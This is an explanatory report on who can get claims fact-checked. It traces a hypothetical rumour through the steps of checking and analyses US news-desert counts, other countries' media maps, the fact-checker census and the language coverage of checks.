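# Who can check a claim: uneven verification capacity and AI-assisted fact-checking

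## What it takes to check a claim

Fact-checking a claim means finding out whether it is true and publishing the answer with the evidence. The claim may come from a minister's speech, a newspaper article, a Facebook post or a voice message shared among neighbours. As early as the 1920s, American magazines, including *Time*, employed people to verify names, dates and figures before printing. Checking claims that are already public is a newer practice, which *An Exploratory Study of Fact-Checking Practices in Conflict and Authoritarian Contexts* (Badji, Orgeret and Mutsvairo, 2024) dates to the United States of the Reagan years.

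This newer kind of checking grew fast. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2023), a journalism research centre that keeps a worldwide census, counted 11 fact-checking sites in 2008 and 424 in 2022. Africa had one organisation in 2012, Africa Check in Johannesburg, and about 40 by 2023. Growth then nearly stopped. According to Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, the total rose slightly to a peak of 464 in 2024, after which more than 30 projects stopped publishing in one year while 10 started, leaving 437 in June 2026. (The lab revises its past totals when it discovers older projects, so figures from different editions do not match exactly.) The fall is modest so far. As Jacobson (2026) pointed out in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, the total is still above the 419 of 2020.

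Checking a claim takes people, records, money and command of a language, and some places have far more of these than others. The consequences can be serious. In April 2024 a boat carrying about 130 people sank off Nampula province in northern Mozambique. DW reported that the death toll had reached 96 and that, according to a provincial official, misinformation about a cholera outbreak had made people panic and flee. AIRA (2024), a rumour-monitoring alliance that works with the World Health Organization in Africa, made the case its top concern that week. The boat was also badly overcrowded, and the link to the rumour rests on officials' accounts. But rumours and mistrust around cholera had caused other harm in the province. Respondents in *A rapid qualitative assessment of oral cholera vaccine anticipated acceptability* recalled attacks on health workers over cholera and the chlorination of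 wells, and complained that nobody had properly informed community leaders beforehand.

### One rumour, six steps

In an invented hill district of 80,000 people, a voice message in the local language spreads through WhatsApp groups on a Monday morning, claiming that someone has poisoned the reservoir and that two children are dead. By noon, families are fetching water from the river. Working fact-checkers have described most of the obstacles that follow.

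Researchers divide the work of checking a claim into different numbers of steps. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), a study of ten fact-checkers on five continents, uses four. *True or False* (Micallef, Armacost and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries, uses five. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technical literature, lists nine, including correcting published verdicts. The lists differ mostly in where they separate one step from the next. Six steps are enough to follow a single claim: somebody notices it, chooses it for checking, compares it with earlier checks, tests it against evidence, reaches a verdict, and delivers the verdict to the people who heard the claim.

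Checkers have to notice a claim before they can check it. Outsiders cannot search a private WhatsApp group, so a member has to pass the message to a checker. Fact-checkers in Africa, Asia and Latin America often publish a phone number, called a tipline, to which readers can forward doubtful messages. In the study by Micallef and colleagues, all of the interviewees from those regions watched WhatsApp, while those from Europe and North America rarely mentioned it. A tipline depends on people who doubt what they hear. In *Rumour has it*, a guide for humanitarian workers, Bugge (2017) warns that people who believe a rumour do not think of it as one, so asking them what rumours they have heard may turn up nothing. Bugge recommends open conversation in the language people find most comfortable. *Steps to Address Rumors*, from Ethiopia's Ministry of Health, suggests radio call-in shows, volunteers,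 health hotlines and house visits.

In the hypothetical district, a nurse hears the message from a patient and forwards it to a fact-checking desk in the capital. Without her, the desk would not have received the message, and the missed claim would have gone unrecorded, since nobody keeps statistics on claims that never reach a checker.

Fact-checkers have to choose among the claims they receive. One Argentine checker told Micallef and colleagues about receiving more than 300 requests a day, more than people could manage. Editors commonly ask how far a claim has spread and whether they can verify it, and a rumour in one small district will rank below almost any national one on spread. But a checker in Kazakhstan said his organisation had come to see spread alone as a poor criterion, and most of the 21 checkers gave more weight to the harm a claim could do.

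The second test, whether a claim is verifiable, disadvantages the district more than it seems to. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes one definition of a checkable claim as one that readily available evidence can settle. By that standard, the same claim about a reservoir is checkable in a city that publishes its water tests online but not in a district that leaves them unpublished. Some interviewees from poorer countries restricted themselves to claims that open sources could settle. Fear also limits which claims are checked. Fact-checkers in Mali told Badji and colleagues that they avoid claims about the government and the army. The invented rumour passes the verifiability test because an editor at the desk grew up two valleys away.

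Comparing a new message with past fact-checks can save a checker days if both make the same claim. GhanaFact, a Ghanaian fact-checking organisation, traced a message about "poisonous" Dew bottled water back to 2011, when it circulated first in Nigeria and then in Ghana, and regulators in both countries denied it. The hoax kept circulating, and Africa Check's *Poisoned Dew bottled water hoax still being shared online* lists five outlets that had already debunked it. But these fact-checks are about imported bottles, so they would not answer the district's question about its reservoir. People and software both match claims routinely, yet Kekatos and colleagues found no stated criterion for when a match is correct.

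Matching a rumour to an earlier check requires a searchable archive and someone who understands the languages of both. Even a good match may not be enough. During the Covid-19 pandemic, fact-checkers interviewed by Micallef and colleagues redid checks that organisations abroad had already published, because their own readers did not know the foreign experts and needed a report in the local language. Of the six steps, this is the only one a checker can skip and still finish, but skipping it leaves less time for other claims in the queue.

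The people Warren and colleagues interviewed saw testing a claim against evidence as the core of their work. They wanted primary sources, meaning the record itself, the official responsible or the person who first made the claim. For the reservoir claim, those would be the utility's test results, the hospital's admissions records and someone who has seen the dam.

When a rumour spread in Karachi that someone had poisoned the main water supply line, a water board official denied it outright, according to Dawn's *KWSB shoots down rumours of water poisoning*. The board also sent samples from three filter plants to a laboratory that would report in a day or two. The official had an interest in keeping people calm and spoke before the results were in, so only the samples could settle whether the rumour was true.

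In the invented district, the utility's one engineer refers the caller to the ministry, and the ministry answers on Thursday. Such delays are ordinary. A British checker said that a government press office can take days to explain its own statistics, and a checker in Kyrgyzstan said that most checks take two to three days and hard ones a month or more. In less developed regions, the relevant report is often not online. allAfrica's *Behind the Facts 2025* describes how checkers in Ethiopia and Sudan, where governments restrict public data, assemble answers from satellite images, foreign datasets and local contacts. Poor access can also keep an organisation from being certified. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which is based at the Poynter Institute in Florida and certifies fact-checking organisations, rejected one Ethiopian applicant over its use of sources, then let it reapply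 after it explained how hard primary sources were to get. If no source responds, a careful checker can publish only an account of what she tried.

**Reaching a verdict.** The laboratory finds no poison, but it does find bacteria, which entered the system when a pump failed on Sunday. The editor from two valleys away notices that the word for "poisoned" in the message can also mean "spoiled", so what looked like a malicious hoax may be a garbled report of a real fault. A verdict of "false" would be accurate about the poison but might lead people to drink the tap water again. MindaNews, a newsroom in the southern Philippines, faced a similar case when local posts blamed Davao City's tap water for an outbreak of diarrhoea. It rated the claim partly false and in need of context.

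Judgements like these benefit from a second reader. At one Polish organisation the whole team has to agree before an article appears, and a Nigerian checker said that at least three colleagues examine each of his reports. The organisations that Badji and colleagues studied in Ethiopia and Mali had two to four checkers. If a team that small loses the only person who speaks a language, nobody is left to catch double meanings in it.

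**Delivering.** The desk publishes on Thursday evening, on its website, in the national language. Few people in the district will read it. Mali has this problem nationally. Its fact-checking organisations write in French, which much of the population does not read well, and publish online, while radio remains the most popular medium. Some produce audio versions of their articles in Bambara and other national languages, and some work with community radio stations that do the translating. La Voix de Mopti, one of the Malian outlets, also enlists the administrators of WhatsApp groups, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Francophone media normalise fact-checking with creativity*. In the invented district, the nurse records a summary and the local radio station plays it at seven on Friday morning, when some families have already been drinking from the river for four days.

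### Capacity, coverage and three different counts

*Verification capacity* is a community's ability to get the claims that matter to it checked, in a language it uses and in time to be useful. The invented district has a little, which depends on a nurse, an editor's childhood and a radio station. Because the steps depend on one another, strengthening one may do nothing for a community that has trouble with another. For example, faster search software in the capital would not have brought the ministry's answer any sooner.

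*Coverage rate* is the share of false or doubtful claims circulating in a community that receive a check its members can find and read. Suppose 40 such claims circulate in the district in a month. Fact-checkers publish checks on six of them, and residents can find and read four of the six. The coverage rate is 4/40, or 10 per cent. The measure doesn't account for speed, so a correct answer that arrives three weeks late raises coverage but adds almost nothing to capacity. The denominator is a harder problem because nobody has a list of every claim in circulation. Any estimate depends on how well someone has listened, so a community to which nobody listens will seem to have few doubtful claims and misleadingly high coverage.

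The number of fact-checkers, the number of claims they check and the number of people they reach can change separately, though people often conflate them. Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, reported that the number of active projects had fallen by about 2 per cent since the end of 2024. The number of articles carrying ClaimReview, a tag that helps search engines recognise fact-checks, fell by about 6 per cent, from 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 to 38,000 in the same months of 2025. This count misses organisations that do not use the tag, but a survey of 141 organisations also suggests a decline. In that survey, the International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), the share of respondents covering a topic fell in every category. Having many checkers does not guarantee wide coverage either. The United States has dozens of projects, but Poynter reported that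 politicians in 29 states get little scrutiny for what they say.

Ethiopia and Mali show how much reach can differ from the other two. When Badji and colleagues began their study in 2022, they identified seven fact-checking organisations in Mali and two in Ethiopia. But the Ethiopian organisations publish directly in Amharic, Tigrinya, Afan Oromo and Somali, while the Malian ones start from French, and one of the seven had published nothing since July 2023. Reach also has the weakest evidence of the three. An Indian checker told Micallef and colleagues that even several outlets debunking the same claim do not, together, reach everyone who believes it, but this was his impression from the job and he had no measurements.

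### Who does the checking

Different kinds of checker are good at different steps. Local reporters often check claims without calling it fact-checking. They hear rumours early, know whom to call and publish where residents already look. News deserts, which are areas with no locally based source of news, have no such reporters.

Fact-checking organisations are newsrooms, nonprofits or teams that regularly publish reasoned verdicts on public claims. Their strength is their method, and those with IFCN certification commit to naming their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. Most cover a whole country or several, so a rumour in one district competes for their attention with claims from elsewhere. Some local newsrooms in the United States now publish short fact-checks of their own, which blurs the line between fact-checkers and local reporters.

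Crowds check claims through schemes such as X's Community Notes. Users write a correction, and the platform shows it only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. These schemes can work without a newsroom, but they need enough writers and raters who understand the post, and they cover only the platforms that run them.

AI systems carry out some of these steps or attempt all of them. Guo and colleagues trace the basic design to a 2014 proposal by Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel, who split checking into software tasks of identifying a claim, finding evidence and producing a verdict. Later systems added the search for earlier checks. Many fact-checking organisations use such tools to help with their work, and members of the public can now put a claim to a chatbot directly. These tools can compare a message with thousands of archived checks in seconds, but someone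 still had to sample the water in the invented district.

Anyone judging how well a particular community can check claims, and whether an AI tool would help, has these questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. Does anyone report the news from the place itself?
2. Which fact-checking organisations cover it, and in which languages do they publish?
3. Where there are no such organisations, do community notes fill the gap?
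4. Can software spot claims in the community's language and match them to checks written in another?
5. How much written evidence about the place exists for a person or a program to find?
6. Does a system that reaches sound verdicts in English also reach them in the community's language?
7. What do people learn if they skip the checkers and ask a chatbot?
8. Which funders, platforms or AI companies could end the checking by withdrawing?
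9. Does the tool under consideration improve matters when someone tries it on the community's own claims?

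## Counting local reporters and mapping news deserts

Finding out whether anyone reports from a particular place is easier in the United States than in almost any other country. Penelope Abernathy, a former newspaper executive, began counting local outlets while at the University of North Carolina and brought the project to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school in 2021. Its data go back to 2005, and Medill now publishes a count each autumn. The count classifies only whole counties as news deserts.

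The October 2026 count of news deserts was the highest so far. The Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), a podcast with the researchers, reports that 238 counties are news deserts, 26 more than a year earlier. Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) calls this the largest one-year rise in at least five years. How well the count reflects a community's ability to check claims depends on what the researchers accept as a news source.

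### How the count works

The Medill Local News Initiative starts with lists of outlets that might qualify, according to the *Methodology* for its 2025 edition. Newspapers come mainly from the membership lists of state press associations, websites from associations of independent and nonprofit publishers, and public stations from the national broadcasters NPR and PBS. Most of the outlets that serve ethnic communities come from earlier directories. In 2025, the researchers had close to 6,000 newspapers, more than 12,000 websites, and some 2,000 broadcasters and ethnic outlets to examine.

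Next they check what each outlet publishes. Where they can, they read several editions of a newspaper to see whether it covers school boards, county commissioners and the other "critical information needs" listed by the US Federal Communications Commission. They leave out advertising sheets, business journals, community newsletters, AI-generated content farms, and anything printed monthly or every two weeks. Patch, a chain with about 11,000 local websites, was too large to read by hand, so the team wrote a program that collected the ten latest stories from each site. A site passed if at least two of those stories were original reporting from the past month, and only 535 sites passed. The final database has about 8,000 outlets, more than 5,400 of them newspapers.

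The researchers then assign each outlet to the county where it is based and count the outlets in each county. A county with none is a news desert. Counties suit this purpose because the census publishes income, age and population for each one, and because Medill's data are not broken down below the county level (Malthouse, Choi and colleagues, 2023, *Forecasting Future News Deserts*).

Metzger (2025), in *The State of Local News 2025*, calculated that public radio signals reach 82 per cent of news deserts once relay transmitters are included. Those counties still count as deserts because the stations are based elsewhere. For someone who wants a local rumour checked, that is the right choice, since a relay brings in a distant station's programmes but not a reporter. At a webinar covered in What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025), Zach Metzger, who directs the count, said that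 public radio's reporting network needs to grow to match its distribution network. It may shrink instead, because Congress withdrew more than $1 billion from public broadcasting in July 2025. In nine counties, a public station is the only local source.

### Why the yearly figures do not subtract

The 2025 report listed 213 counties with no local news source and 1,524 with only one when it came out, according to *Digital startups are a bright spot* (Kennedy, 2025). The 2026 count of 238 counties with none is 25 higher, but Medill announced a rise of 26. A small revision explains the difference. The web edition of the Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) still has 213, while Metzger's version has 212 counties with none and 1,525 with one. The totals are the same, so one county seems to have moved from the first group to the second. The announced rise of 26 matches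 the revised count of 212.

Earlier counts changed in the same way. Axios' *Most U.S. counties have little to no local news sources* (2024) reported 208 news deserts for 2024, and the next year's report lowered that count to 206.

| Edition | News deserts as first reported | Figure after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 204 | none found |
| 2024 | 208 | 206 |
| 2025 | 213 | 212 |
| 2026 | 238 | none yet |

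These corrections of one or two counties are small compared with a rise of 26, but they are about as large as some of the earlier yearly changes, so little can be concluded from the difference between 2023 and 2024.

The 2026 edition also added commercial television to the database. Counting more types of outlet can only take counties off the list, so this change cannot have caused the increase.

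It is also unclear whether newspapers are closing much faster. Metzger counted 148 papers lost to closures and mergers in the year before the 2025 report. The Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) counts 170 closures in the 14 months from July 2025 to August 2026. Both come to about 12 a month, although the second figure may leave out mergers and so understate the losses. The location of the closures probably matters more than the rate. Roughly half of all counties had only one local news source in 2025, and such a county becomes a news desert when it loses its weekly.

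Thirty newspapers closed in Illinois over those 14 months, including more than a dozen that Paddock Publications shut in June 2026. Five counties along a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois now have essentially no local journalism. Owners of small papers there and elsewhere faced falling revenue while the price of newsprint rose by nearly 18 per cent in a year.

The most widely repeated figure is that about 50 million Americans have little or no access to local news. This includes people in counties with one news source as well as those with none, and most of the 50 million live in places that still have a newspaper. A Courier-Herald article on the 2025 report stated that more than half of US counties are news deserts, which is true only if counties with one source are included. By Medill's own definition, under 8 per cent of counties are news deserts in 2026.

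### Who lives in a news desert, and where new outlets open

Metzger compared residents of news deserts with the national population and with residents of 249 "watch list" counties, which have one news source and a high risk of losing it.

| | News deserts | Watch list | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income | $61,595 | $54,135 | $77,719 |
| Adults with a bachelor's degree | 20.5% | 19.4% | 36.2% |
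| Median age | 43.5 | 45.2 | 39.2 |
| Below the poverty line | 16.4% | 18.3% | 12.5% |

Almost 80 per cent of the deserts are in counties that the US Department of Agriculture classes as predominantly rural. On average, fewer than half of their residents can get the fastest wired internet service, so a news website would not reach everyone. The watch-list counties are poorer and older than the deserts, which suggests that the next places to lose their reporters will be no better able to pay for new ones.

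New outlets mostly open outside news deserts. The Medill team identified 287 startups between 2022 and 2026, 75 of them in the last year. Most are digital, and according to What Works, fewer than 10 per cent of digital-only outlets are in rural counties. An article in CJR, a journalism magazine, reported that most startups in an earlier Medill report opened where local news was already strong. Metzger examined the 10,000 largest journalism grants of the past five years, worth over $1.1 billion, and found that 98 per cent of the money went to organisations in metropolitan areas.

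Illinois gives tax credits to outlets that keep their journalists, and more than half of the 120 recipients were outside the Chicago area. In southern Illinois, a $100,000 grant helped start a nonprofit that will pay students and freelancers to cover the area's new news deserts, though that amount will not replace five counties' newspapers.

### Predicting the next deserts

Medill also forecasts where local news will disappear. Malthouse and colleagues' model uses each county's 2018 data to predict its number of newspapers in 2023, then applies the same relationship to 2023 data to forecast 2028. Its inputs are population, median age, household income, the percentages of Black and Hispanic residents, and the number of newspapers five years earlier. The weight of each input varies between small, medium and large counties.

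The method is Poisson regression, a standard tool for counts. It produces an expected number of newspapers, μ, through the equation

log(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the inputs and the β's are weights estimated from the data. The chance that the county will have no newspaper is then e^(−μ). A typical county with one newspaper in 2023 has an expected count of 0.97 for 2028, and e^(−0.97) is about 0.38, so the model gives it a 38 per cent chance of having none.

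The researchers tested the model on 633 counties they had held back, where it explained 89.7 per cent of the variation in newspaper counts. A simpler model that used only the earlier number of newspapers explained 88.5 per cent. Most counties keep roughly the number of papers they had, and income, age and the other variables add little. Malthouse and colleagues also caution that telling a county with one paper from a county with none, the distinction that matters here, is much harder than telling a county with dozens from one with none.

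The probabilities look far too high. In 2023 there were 1,628 counties with a single newspaper. If each had about a 38 per cent chance of losing it, some 620 would have no newspaper by 2028. Three of the five years have passed, and the number of news deserts has risen by 34. Some counties may have lost a paper and kept another kind of outlet, but that can hardly explain so large a gap, since most single-source counties in 2025 still had their weekly. The likely cause is the Poisson assumption, which treats a county's number of papers as if chance decided it afresh each time, when a weekly that exists this year usually exists next year. The ranking of counties may still be useful for deciding where to look first. Medill's 2025 watch list, which gives its counties a greater than 40 per cent chance of becoming deserts within ten years, is best used in the same way.

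Finding out whether a county has a reporter requires checking directly, because demographic data alone is not enough to locate news deserts. *Predicting News Deserts Using Supervised Machine Learning* (2024) describes models that used Medill's 2022 data to identify existing deserts from counties' population, economy, broadband access and voting. The best model found 20 of the 41 deserts among 601 test counties and wrongly flagged 22 other counties.

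### What a count of outlets misses

Dan Kennedy, who teaches journalism at Northeastern University, objects that counting by county hides the towns in Massachusetts that nobody covers. The state has 351 cities and towns in 14 counties, about 25 per county. One surviving newspaper keeps a whole county off the list of news deserts, even if its reporters never visit most of the towns. The same problem affects cities. Metzger found that almost 70 per cent of the 3,500 newspapers lost since 2005 disappeared from mainly urban counties, and that Milwaukee lost 80 per cent of its papers. Few of those closures created a news desert, because another outlet in the county survived.

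Medill tracks more than 650 ethnic and foreign-language outlets, but it counts a county with one English-language weekly as having a source for all its residents, including those who do not read English. Those residents may have no local outlet that can check claims in their language.

Abernathy used the term "ghost newspapers" for papers that still publish under an old name but have too few journalists to cover their area. Medill's review of content should remove the emptiest of them from its count. But a paper that prints some local news can pass the review, and it then counts as one outlet whether its newsroom has one journalist or fifty. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional daily that is not a ghost newspaper, has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, who used to work there, said that nobody routinely gets to outlying places such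 as Alexander County.

The Local Journalist Index counts reporters instead. It comes from Muck Rack, a company that tracks journalists' published work, and Rebuild Local News, a nonprofit that campaigns for public support of local journalism. Google Maps Mania's *The Death of Local News* (2025) reports that the first edition drew on more than 100,000 journalists and 3.5 million articles a day. The index converts journalists into "local journalist equivalents", counting a freelancer or part-timer as less than a full-time reporter, and divides by population. In the 2025 edition the national average was 8.2 per 100,000 people. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) classes about 70 per cent of counties as severely short of coverage. By that standard the shortage is about nine times as widespread as a list of 238 deserts implies. Rebuild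 Local News has a cause to promote, and the cut-off for "severely" is a judgement, but one would expect a higher figure once thinly staffed papers stop counting as full coverage.

The two methods can give very different results for the same place. Kotzebue, a town north of the Arctic Circle, is the seat of Alaska's Northwest Arctic Borough, the equivalent of a county. Its public radio station, KOTZ, is the only local news source for a region larger than Indiana, according to Liam Scott's chapter in Metzger's report. The station has one reporter, Desiree Hagen, and the town and surrounding villages have about 6,200 people.

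Medill's map shows this as a county with limited access to news, where one closure would create a news desert. But one reporter for 6,200 people works out at 16 per 100,000, about twice the national average, which looks like generous coverage. (This is simple division; the index's own figure could be zero if Muck Rack does not pick up Hagen's radio stories.) Hagen's subjects include coastal erosion, a disputed road, a declining caribou herd and a zinc mine due to close. She told Scott, "I feel like I produce so many stories, and also not enough stories."

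Counting reporters per head makes small places look better covered than they are, because the amount that needs watching does not shrink in proportion to the population. A borough of 6,200 still has a government, a hospital and a water supply. Counting outlets per county makes big places look better covered than they are, because it does not adjust for population. Anyone assessing a community needs both figures, plus one that neither project publishes, the number of reporters who could reach the site of a rumour within a day and speak to people there in their own language.

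### What people use instead

In July and August 2025 Medill commissioned a survey of 1,000 people, half of them in news deserts. According to beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*, the polling firm Qualtrics conducted the survey, and 51 per cent of the people in deserts who follow the news daily got local news from non-journalistic sources such as social media groups, influencers, friends and family. About 500 respondents lived in deserts and not all of them followed the news daily, so the margin of error is more than four percentage points either way, and the figure supports nothing more precise than "about half".

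MediaPost's *Starved For News* lists the sources people named:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Social media groups or pages | 42% |
| Local television | 41% |
| Search engines | 35% |
| Friends and family | 33% |
| Social media influencers | 30% |
| Local radio or local news podcasts | 25% |

Television ranks high on the list and is a real source of news, but the stations are usually in a city some distance away and will seldom send anyone to look into a rumour in one small town. The Facebook group at the top of the list may well be where the rumour started. Its members sometimes know the answer, and a neighbour who has just driven past a supposedly closed bridge is better placed than any newsroom to say whether it is open. But when nobody has driven past, no one in the group has the job of telephoning the highway department.

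Many respondents did not feel that they were missing anything. Media Confidential's *News Deserts Turning To Alternatives For Local News* (2026) adds that 46 per cent of people in news deserts trust local news, compared with 59 per cent elsewhere. The lower trust could be a result of losing local reporters or one of the reasons they could not stay in business, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a fact-checker from outside should not expect much goodwill.

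### Counts in other countries

Brazil has the closest equivalent to the American project. The *Atlas da Notícia*, which the journalism institute Projor runs with the data company Volt Data Lab, lists print, online, radio and television outlets in each of the country's 5,570 municipalities. In its 2023 edition, 2,712 municipalities (49 per cent), home to about 26.7 million people, had no local outlet. The atlas classes municipalities with one or two outlets as "almost deserts". Municipalities are generally smaller than American counties, so the Brazilian map can show a town without an outlet that a county count would miss. The two national percentages are therefore not comparable.

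*Uncovering News Deserts in Europe* (2024), from the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom in Florence, rates the risks in each of the 27 European Union countries, based on national experts' answers to a common set of questions. It defines a news desert as an area or a social community in which people have difficulty getting sufficient, reliable and independent local information. Unlike the American definition, this can include a linguistic minority in a well-covered city. Funders can use the ratings to see which countries need attention, but the ratings don't show conditions in individual districts. In the United Kingdom, the Public Interest News Foundation maps outlets by local authority district, which is closer to the American method.

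Most African and Asian countries have no list as complete as Brazil's. Copying the American method would also produce misleading counts in many of them. About two thirds of the outlets in Medill's database are newspapers, but in Mali the most popular medium is radio. Someone assessing a Malian district would do better to start with its radio stations, asking which languages each broadcasts in and whether it employs any reporters or only reads out news from the capital.

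### What happens when local news disappears

Economists and political scientists have studied the effects of newspaper closures for years, and three results come up repeatedly.

*Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) compared the interest on local government bonds in US counties that lost a newspaper with the interest in similar counties that did not. In the long run, borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after a closure, which adds $5,000 to $11,000 a year on a $10 million loan. Rebuild Local News estimates the national total at $1.1 billion a year. The proposed explanation is that lenders charge more when nobody is watching how officials spend the money.

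Matherly and Greenwood, in *No News Is Bad News* (2024), tracked federal corruption prosecutions in districts where a major daily newspaper closed. Charges rose by about 7 per cent compared with districts that kept their newspapers. They interpret this as a rise in corruption, which is plausible because having fewer reporters to expose wrongdoing might be expected to reduce the number of cases. But a change in prosecutors' priorities could also affect the number of charges.

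*The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) measured how voter turnout changed when American daily newspapers opened or closed between 1869 and 2004. One additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. The first paper in a market raised it by about one point, and the second and third added much less. This is some support for treating the step from one source to none as the important one. However, most of the period predates the internet, and the study covers dailies, while the typical last paper in an American county today is a weekly.

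None of the three studies measured whether false claims went unanswered. They show that local reporting changes how officials and voters behave. The same reporters probably affect rumours too, but that is an inference. In its own summary, as carried by MDDC Press, a regional press association, Medill asserts that losing local news contributes to the spread of misinformation, but it cites no study of that effect. A direct test would collect the doubtful claims circulating in a set of counties before and after their last newspaper closed, and compare the share that were answered. It would also have to track the number of claims, because a closure may remove both the answers to rumours and the reporters best placed to notice them early. The lost stories also matter later, because they would have been written evidence for an AI system to search when someone asks about the place.

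## Counting fact-checking organisations by country and language

A place without local reporters may still have a fact-checking organisation that covers it from the capital or from abroad. The Duke Reporters' Lab census is the widest list of these organisations, with 437 active projects across 116 countries and 70 languages. How much they can help a community depends partly on what Duke counts as a project.

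### What Duke counts

*How We Identify Fact-Checkers* (Adair and Stencel, 2016) sets out the lab's rules, which were last revised in 2020. A project has to publish regularly and either verify claims by prominent people and institutions, debunk rumours, or track whether politicians keep their promises. The lab also considers whether the project examines all political sides, names its sources, explains its methods and discloses its funding. A site that only tracks a president's campaign promises can qualify, although it would not help people check a claim about their reservoir.

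The lab counts each major outlet of a larger organisation separately, including PolitiFact's partnerships in American states and the country pages of Africa Check and the news agency Agence France-Presse. It mostly does not count translations, so a newsroom that publishes every check in six languages will usually appear once. It also lists projects that work mainly during elections as "active" between elections if they have done so over several election cycles, so a country's only entry may be dormant when a rumour spreads.

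The IFCN, by contrast, certifies only organisations that apply and pass an assessment, and it generally counts each one once, however many outlets it runs. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025), a study of X's correction scheme in different languages, found 185 organisations on the IFCN's list, fewer than half of Duke's total. The difference in rules probably also explains why Duke counted 66 or 67 African projects when others counted about 40 African organisations.

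Ryan reported that Africa, Asia, Europe, North America and South America each lost a handful of fact-checking projects last year, while Australia stayed at four. The ten projects that opened included Thibitisha Fact in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which began publishing in early 2025, and The ClarityDesk in South Sudan, which started that June. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than 100 million people and four national languages besides French. A new project there is a gain, but someone assessing fact-checking capacity in a particular district would still need to know which of those languages it publishes in and whether its staff can reach the district.

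### Projects per million people

Dividing the number of fact-checking projects by population gives a rough comparison between countries. The United States had 61 projects at the end of 2025 for about 340 million people, or about 0.18 per million. India has about two dozen projects for about 1.45 billion people, or about 0.017 per million, roughly a tenth of the US rate.

The table adds three regions and a small country, using project counts from the Ryan census of 2025 and rounded populations.

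| Place | Projects | Population (millions) | Projects per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (end of 2024) | 139 | 745 | 0.19 |
| United States (end of 2025) | 61 | 340 | 0.18 |
| South America (end of 2024) | 38–39 | 435 | 0.09 |
| Cambodia (2025) | 1 | 17.5 | 0.06 |
| Africa (end of 2024) | 66–67 | 1,500 | 0.04 |
| India (2026) | about 24 | 1,450 | 0.017 |

These ratios are useful only for spotting large differences. Cambodia's single project gives it more than three times India's rate, but one team is unlikely to check more claims than India's two dozen. The counting rules also favour the United States over India, because they count each American state partnership separately but may count an Indian organisation once even if it translates its work for readers in several states. Some American projects cover only one state, so politicians in many states can still get little scrutiny despite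 the country's 61 projects.

### Small teams and the pressure on them

A list of organisations does not show how large each one is. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) gives the full results of the survey mentioned earlier, which covered 141 organisations working in 71 countries, or 77.5 per cent of the IFCN's signatories. Of the organisations surveyed, 61.7 per cent have ten or fewer full-time employees, and 35.5 per cent have five or fewer.

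The checker in Kyrgyzstan quoted earlier said most checks take two to three days. At that pace, three people working only on checks would finish about six a week. The Argentine newsroom that received more than 300 requests a day could check only a tiny fraction of them, even with ten times the staff.

Many budgets are small too. In 2025, 14.2 per cent of the organisations spent under $20,000, or less than $1,700 a month, and another 22.7 per cent had between $20,000 and $100,000. The survey excluded parent organisations' budgets, so a desk inside a large newspaper may have lawyers and an office that its own figure does not include. But the survey covers only certified organisations, and the uncertified projects on Duke's list may well be poorer.

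Fact-checking organisations spend part of this limited capacity dealing with threats. In the same survey, 65 per cent reported harassment or threats during 2025, down from 78 per cent the year before, and 17.1 per cent said harassment had forced them to change how they work, for example by altering bylines or pausing coverage. Pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities affected 29.2 per cent. The share facing legal action over their journalism rose from 16.4 to 20.4 per cent, and answering a lawsuit can keep a team of four from publishing any checks for weeks.

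The percentages probably understate the problem. They cover only organisations still operating in February 2026, so they leave out any that pressure had already closed. They also miss the claims that checkers avoid. Several Malian teams told Badji and colleagues that they stay away from stories about the army, and such a team might truthfully report no interference.

More than 80 of the projects Duke counts work in countries that Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, rates as particularly dangerous for journalists. They include all those in India and several in Bangladesh, Hong Kong and Egypt. Iran, Cuba and Saudi Arabia have one project each. Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo, had to leave the Republic of the Congo after threats over her reporting on the anniversary of a 1982 airport bombing. A project can stay on a list after its founder goes into exile, even though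 the founder can no longer visit hospitals or officials in the country to check claims.

According to VERA Files' *Global fact checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, IFCN director Angie Holan sees political pressure as a source of uncertainty in Eastern Europe, Latin America, Africa and Asia. Fact-checkers and researchers in richer countries also face political pressure. At the 2026 GlobalFact conference, which Jacobson covered, keynote speaker Nina Jankowicz criticised American efforts to deny visas to misinformation researchers, and congressional investigations that she considered punitive.

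### How many checks each language gets

The number of claims checked is a better guide to capacity than the number of organisations. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analysed 214,646 claims that 236 organisations checked between January 2019 and April 2024. English accounted for 31.6 per cent of them, Arabic for 13.7 per cent and Spanish for 10.6 per cent.

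The order changes when languages are ranked by checks per speaker. Polish has some 5,800 checks for about 40 million speakers, or about 145 per million. Hindi has some 16,100 checks for about 600 million speakers, including those who learned it as a second language. That is about 27 per million, less than a fifth of the Polish rate. Polish speakers are not necessarily better protected, since many Hindi speakers can also read checks in another Indian language.

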